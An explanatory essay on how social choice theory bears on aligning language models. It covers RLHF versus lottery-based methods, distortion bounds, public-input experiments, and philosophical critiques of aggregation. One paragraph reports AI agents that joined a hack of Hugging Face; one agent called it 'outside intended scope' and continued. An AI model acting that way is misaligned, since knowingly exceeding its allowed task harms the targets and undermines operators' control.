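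*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that the two ideas coincide in the ideal case and tests a related method on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The researchers generated 2,048 artificial comparisons between colors. With the preferences of the five people in the earlier example, RLHF made the model answer "red" almost every time, while the lottery method made it answer "blue," the majority's favorite. Without green as an option, RLHF also produced "blue." When the preferences formed a perfect cycle, RLHF settled on one color, while the lottery method gave each color about a third of the time. These results confirm the theory in a very simple case, since choosing among three words is far easier than writing a long answer to a real user.

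The lottery also helps minorities less than one might expect from a random method. If one option beats every other, the lottery always picks it, so in the college example nobody would hear about the Pell Grant. Exact copies of a response do no harm, but Halpern and colleagues note that even very close copies can shift the probabilities.

Its value therefore depends on how common cycles are. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved that with at least three annotators, as the number of responses grows, the chance of a cycle somewhere approaches certainty and the chance that one response beats all the others approaches zero. They assume that annotators draw their rankings independently from one distribution, in which the best response can be better than the worst only by a limited factor. The theorem still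 applies if 90 percent of people would prefer the best response to the worst. But the model leaves out political or cultural groups whose members tend to agree, and developers usually compare only a few responses per prompt, too few to infer much from a result about large numbers.

Liu and colleagues estimated by simulation that about 6 percent of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three responses lead to a cycle. The estimate treats every division as equally likely, so it is not a measured rate among annotators. Dong and colleagues measured how much cycles in real preference data worsened a reward model's fit, which is different from how often they occur.

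### How much usefulness the comparisons hide

Another argument for Nash learning does not depend on cycles. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) score each response's usefulness to each user from 0 to 1. They define a training method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average usefulness to the average the method delivers. A method with a distortion of 2 may deliver only half the average usefulness that was achievable.

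The result depends on a parameter β, which describes how strongly differences in usefulness affect people's choices. This is not the β that sets how strongly scores affect a language model in training. If one response is worth 1 to someone and another is worth 0, that person picks the better one 73 percent of the time when β is 1 and 99 percent of the time when β is 5.

Suppose β is 5 and 20 percent of users value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The remaining 80 percent value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The special answer's average value is 0.2, compared with 0.08 for each of the others, but annotators split about 50–50 on every pair. The minority picks its favorite 99 percent of the time, so the data would look much the same if its preference were far weaker. The majority's slight preference still leads it to choose the other answer over the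 special one 62 percent of the time.

With one comparison per person, no method can reliably find the special answer. Gölz and colleagues use cases like this to prove that, with many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 1.08 when β is 1 and 2.53 when β is 5. Nash learning achieves this bound, so at β = 5 it always delivers at least 39 percent of the best possible average. RLHF does worse. If nothing keeps the language model near its starting point, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about β for large β and grows no faster than β². With such a limit in place, it can grow exponentially.

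The exponential case arises from an unusual mismatch in which most of the comparisons involve a popular response that the language model almost never writes. The reward model fits those comparisons at the expense of the rarer ones, so it inaccurately scores the responses that the language model is likely to write. A developer who collects comparisons on the model's own answers, the favorable case in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, has less reason to switch to Nash learning than the exponential bound suggests.

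### What companies have tried

In practice, companies have asked the public mostly about principles. Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues describe the best-known case in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform that groups people by how they vote. The organizers selected statements with support across these groups, merged similar ones, and trained a model on the result.

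About half of the public's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own list of principles. The model did as well as a comparison model on tests of language and mathematics and showed less social bias. The vote determined which principles to include, but not what the model should do when two of them conflict. In Anthropic's original method, the model revises its answers during training, using a randomly chosen principle for each revision.

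In *Collective Alignment*, published in August 2025, OpenAI compared the views of more than 1,000 people from several countries with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The participants ranked responses to contested questions, and their views largely agreed with the Model Spec. Where they differed, OpenAI decided which changes to make, adopting some and holding back others.

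Anthropic disclosed how its experiment selected principles. Developers are less systematic in disclosing how they combine annotators' judgments. A developer may report that it keeps only majority labels, which amounts to using the Copeland rule, without presenting this data-cleaning step as a voting rule or defending it as one.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, want public input to begin much earlier, with the decision whether to build a system, and to continue through the choice of data, labels and training objectives. They write that a small number of people now typically make those choices centrally.

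## Do these limits show that alignment is more than a technical problem?

The results so far suggest an argument that alignment is partly a political problem:

1. People disagree about how an AI system should behave.
2. The system has to act anyway, and on some matters it acts the same way for everyone.
3. Every aggregation rule gives up some reasonable condition.
4. Choosing which condition to give up is a value judgment.
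5. So engineering alone cannot settle what the system should do.

The third step relies on Arrow's theorem, but the conclusion can be reached without it. In the college admissions example, customers compare only two responses, so majority rule meets all of Arrow's conditions and no cycle can arise. The company still has to decide whether a mild preference among 80 percent of students should outweigh a large loss to the other 20 percent. Arrow's theorem implies that, with three or more options, the company cannot avoid this kind of decision by finding a rule without drawbacks.

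Engineers can measure how often annotators' preferences form cycles or how often a reward model reverses a unanimous preference, which is useful because a flaw that almost never appears matters less. But they can't determine by measurement whether overruling a majority is worse than ignoring a minority with more at stake.

### Who says that alignment is technical?

The argument refutes only the view that engineering could settle whose values an AI should follow. Few people seem to defend that view outright, and it appears more often in critics' descriptions. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) opposes framing alignment as "a purely technical or normative challenge" and calls it a question of governance, about whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan,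 Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe a field focused on "the technical project" of making AI act reliably on the values of one or more people, and they criticize how that field understands values.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, wants AI development to stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved." *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes this as a sign that people expect to solve alignment once and for all. That expectation may be too optimistic, but it doesn't imply that engineers should choose an AI's goals. *AI alignment*, by the researcher Andy Matuschak (2023), uses "technical alignment problem" to mean the problem of building a system that does what its operator would intend, and treats "aligned with what?!" as a separate and very serious problem.

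Part of the dispute is about what "alignment" means. *"AI Alignment" Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three goals that researchers call alignment: systems that carry out tasks reliably, systems that do not worsen society, and systems that do not take over. These goals can conflict. For example, someone worried about misinformation will welcome a model that makes fewer factual errors, while someone worried about a takeover may object to making the model more capable without extra safeguards. Social choice theory is most relevant to the second goal. It is much less relevant to a takeover that everyone would regard as a disaster, since any rule that respects unanimity would reject that outcome.

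### Can we add up how much people care?

One reply to the argument is that Arrow's theorem covers only rankings. Whether the theorem applies came up early in discussions of "coherent extrapolated volition," the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. People might still disagree even then, but if each person's wishes came with numerical strengths, called utilities, the AI could add them up.

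In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave a well-known argument for adding up individual utilities. He assumed that each person ranks gambles by their expected utility, that the collective ranking works the same way, and that the collective is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. He showed that collective utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, but the theorem does not determine the weights.

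In the earlier example, the wealthier students rated the Pell Grant response 5 and the alternative 6, while the poorer students rated them 10 and 2. The Pell Grant response wins if everyone's points count equally, but it loses if a wealthier student's point counts more than twice as much as a poorer student's. The ratings don't determine which weighting is right. Doubling all of one person's utilities leaves that person's choices between gambles unchanged, so those choices don't provide a common unit for comparing different people's utilities.

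A developer could create a unit by giving each person's worst option a 0 and their best a 1. With two options, this turns the sum back into a majority vote, and the Pell Grant response loses by 80 to 20. With three options, it makes the result depend on options that nobody ranks first. Suppose two people value A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, while a third values B at 1 and both A and C at 0. B wins with 2.8 points to A's 2. If C is removed, B becomes the worst option for the first two people and drops to 0, so A wins by 2 to 1.

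In 1977, Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler studied rules that use each person's utilities but do not compare units between people. They proved that, with enough options, any such rule is a dictatorship if it respects unanimity, does not jump when utilities change slightly, and judges any subset of options only by people's utilities for that subset. A developer can avoid both this theorem and Arrow's by treating one person's unit of utility as equal to another's, but that is a decision about how much each person's interests count. Giving everyone the same budget to bid with would keep people from winning by claiming enormous stakes, but it would also set how one person's units compare with another's.

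Strength of preference is also hard to observe. In an earlier example, two populations made the same choices, although the response that was better on average differed between them. Halpern and colleagues explain that randomness in annotators' choices solves this only if the probability of choosing a response rises linearly with its advantage. Only then would the overall share choosing it depend on the average advantage alone. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability rises along a curve.

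Richer data can help. Halpern and colleagues mention asking annotators for the best of three responses and recording how long they take to decide. Using such data still requires an assumption about how the strength of one person's preferences compares with another's. If a developer infers strength from how consistently people choose, a careless annotator will seem to care less than a careful one whose preferences are equally strong.

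Even with perfect measurements of people's utilities, adding them is only one way to combine them. Under addition, a response worth 2 points to everyone ties with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. Multiplying the utilities would favor the first response, because a given total yields a larger product when it is spread evenly.

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018), Peter Eckersley accepts that Arrow's theorem may not apply to an AI that can compare people's preferences, but he points to other impossibility theorems that would. One, from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, concerns populations of different sizes.

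- Raising them to 101 and adding many people at level 1, whose lives are just worth living, does not seem to make things worse.
- If enough people join, it seems at least as good for everyone to live at level 2.
- It would be better still for everyone to live at level 3.
- But the original population at 100 seems at least as good as any number of people at level 3.

These judgments form a circle, so no ranking is consistent with all of them. Better measurement would not help, because in the example we already know everyone's welfare and can compare it. Chatbots rarely determine how many people will exist, but Eckersley's examples include systems that allocate medical resources, which affects how long people live and how many children they have.

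### Would the problem remain if everyone agreed?

Another reply is that aggregation is not the main problem. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, told the podcast AXRP in 2021 that by alignment he meant "intent alignment," which means that an AI is trying to do what you want it to do. His essay *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) separates this from figuring out which thing is right. An assistant that buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them is aligned in this sense, even if the operator prefers oranges.

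Suppose all 23 voters from the earlier example had the same ranking. Arrow's theorem would pose no difficulty, but the developer might still build a system that ignored that ranking. Großmann describes a real failure of this kind, in which AI agents from OpenAI took part in hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope," but continued because the task was otherwise impossible and its peers were doing the same. A better voting rule would not have prevented this, because the agent had already recognized that nobody intended the attack.

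The aggregation theorems describe the ranking inside a reward model, but they imply little about what a language model will do after training on that reward model. Halpern and colleagues note that a reward model can combine preferences well and still produce a language model that doesn't. Großmann also cites an experiment by Gao and co-authors in which training harder on a reward model first improved the results, as judged by a more reliable standard, and then made them worse. This decline can happen even if every annotator agrees.

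The two problems are harder to separate when the operator is a group. If the operator is the 23 voters with their original rankings, "what the operator wants" has no clear meaning until somebody chooses a rule for combining the rankings. Christiano concedes part of this when he calls "what H wants," where H is the operator, even more problematic than "trying," and counts clarifying it as part of the alignment problem.

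The technical method also limits which values a developer can act on. In RLHF, a company that decides to give more weight to stronger preferences cannot reliably do so with one comparison per annotator. This illustrates Gabriel's (2020) argument in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that the technical and normative sides of alignment are interrelated.

Much technical work can go ahead before anyone settles whose values count. For example, a way to detect that a model is deceiving its developers would be useful under almost any aggregation rule. But success at intent alignment would make the political question of whose values count more pressing, since an AI that reliably does what its operator wants gives that operator more power.

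### Decisions that come before the vote

Some ethicists think that advocates of social choice claim too much for it. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers must make three decisions before an AI can follow society's views: whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). They cannot leave these decisions to the AI, because any procedure for deciding who votes needs some initial voters. Women in the United States, for example, first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

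Baum illustrates standing with self-driving cars. Driving faster saves the occupants time, while driving slower saves energy and benefits almost everyone else. A car that learns its driving style from its occupants gives nobody else a say. Standing is harder to settle for future generations, who cannot take part, and for AI systems, which could outvote humanity by copying themselves if they had standing.

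Measurement matters because people do not have one consistent set of values. An environmentalist who drives fast will teach the car different values by driving than by answering a questionnaire. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people weigh the future against the present. The estimated yearly discount rates ranged from −6 percent, which means valuing future gains more than present ones, to infinity, which means ignoring the future. Some of the variation came from what people were valuing, such as money or health, but much of it seems to have come from how the researchers measured the rates.

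Baum also questions the idea that a crowd gives better answers on ethics, because deciding what "better" means requires an ethical view from outside the vote. Conitzer, Russell and their co-authors made their claim about accuracy for questions of fact, so this objection does not undermine it, but the claim does not carry over to moral disagreements. Baum (2024) adds in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that people could bias such a system by manipulating the values of the society it learns from.

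Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, make a related argument directly against the position paper. Their example is a system that must decide whether to remove a post containing "Napalm Girl," the photograph of a naked child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War. Removing the post protects children but suppresses a historical document. Keeping it protects children poorly but serves history and public access well. If an option needs two points in its favor, keeping the post is the only permitted choice. If a single point against an option rules it out, neither choice is permitted.

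Even one person deciding alone needs a way to combine moral considerations. A developer who puts the question to a vote leaves that weighing to the voters, but still has to choose who votes, how to collect their judgments, and which rule to use to combine them. Baum and Slavkovik conclude that social aggregation "merely relocates" moral aggregation, often opaquely.

In their position paper, Conitzer and colleagues concede most of this and do not treat aggregation as morally neutral. They say that developers must consider who the stakeholders are and how to weigh their input, and they leave the legal and political side to future research. They ask whether the norms of democratic voting apply to AI at all. They note that small children and animals may need others to represent them, and that correcting annotators' mistakes could become a way to remove inconvenient feedback. The remaining disagreement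 is mostly about emphasis. Conitzer and colleagues expect a principled method to produce a fairer system, while Baum and Slavkovik want developers to give explicit moral reasons for each choice so that others can challenge them.

### Principles and roles instead of preferences

Other philosophers would change what an AI aligns with. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, reject two common targets, human intentions and the formula that AI should be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that these targets give too little guidance when a system affects several parties, and don't give enough weight to the need to justify the system to the people it affects. They propose aligning AI with principles produced by a fair process instead.

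Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but objects that it moves the problem "from finding the right values to defining a fair process." The objection is correct, though moving the problem can make it easier, since people who will never agree about religion may still agree on how to run a hearing or an election. But a fair process needs participants and a rule for when they fail to agree. If that rule is a vote over three or more options, Arrow's theorem applies.

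A process may also be fair without giving a developer the authority to act on its results. Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* that, when reasonable people disagree, crowdsourcing, RLHF and training on written principles neither make morally controversial outputs politically legitimate nor give good enough grounds for thinking them correct.

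Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong starting point, because people construct them from deeper reasons and values. Someone torn between honesty and kindness may have no common scale for comparing the two, and a single score would then misrepresent even that one person. Annotators' choices also may not express their own preferences. For example, an annotator told to pick the less harmful response is judging harm, and might personally prefer the other response.

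Their alternative is to align each system with standards for its social role, which the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. A tutoring program, for example, might refuse to write a student's essay even if most students want it to. This narrows the disagreement, since people can accept a standard for tutors without sharing a view of the good life, but some parents and teachers will still want a stricter tutor than others. If everyone has to agree, any party can block a change, which favors the developer's defaults.

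A rule for combining preferences can avoid Arrow's impossibility result if it may leave some pairs of options unranked. For example, a rule that ranks one option above another only when everyone prefers it meets all of Arrow's other conditions. Eckersley proposes a similar remedy for the population theorem, arguing that a system's objective should sometimes treat two outcomes as impossible to compare. He proves that at least two of the comparisons in a cycle like Arrhenius's must be left undecided, because if only one were, the others would imply an answer to it.

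However, such a ranking gives no guidance where people disagree. Among the 23 voters, no option has unanimous support over another, so the ranking would be empty. Eckersley suggests that an uncertain system could do nothing, choose at random, look for a clearly better option, or ask a human supervisor, who would have to make the value judgment.
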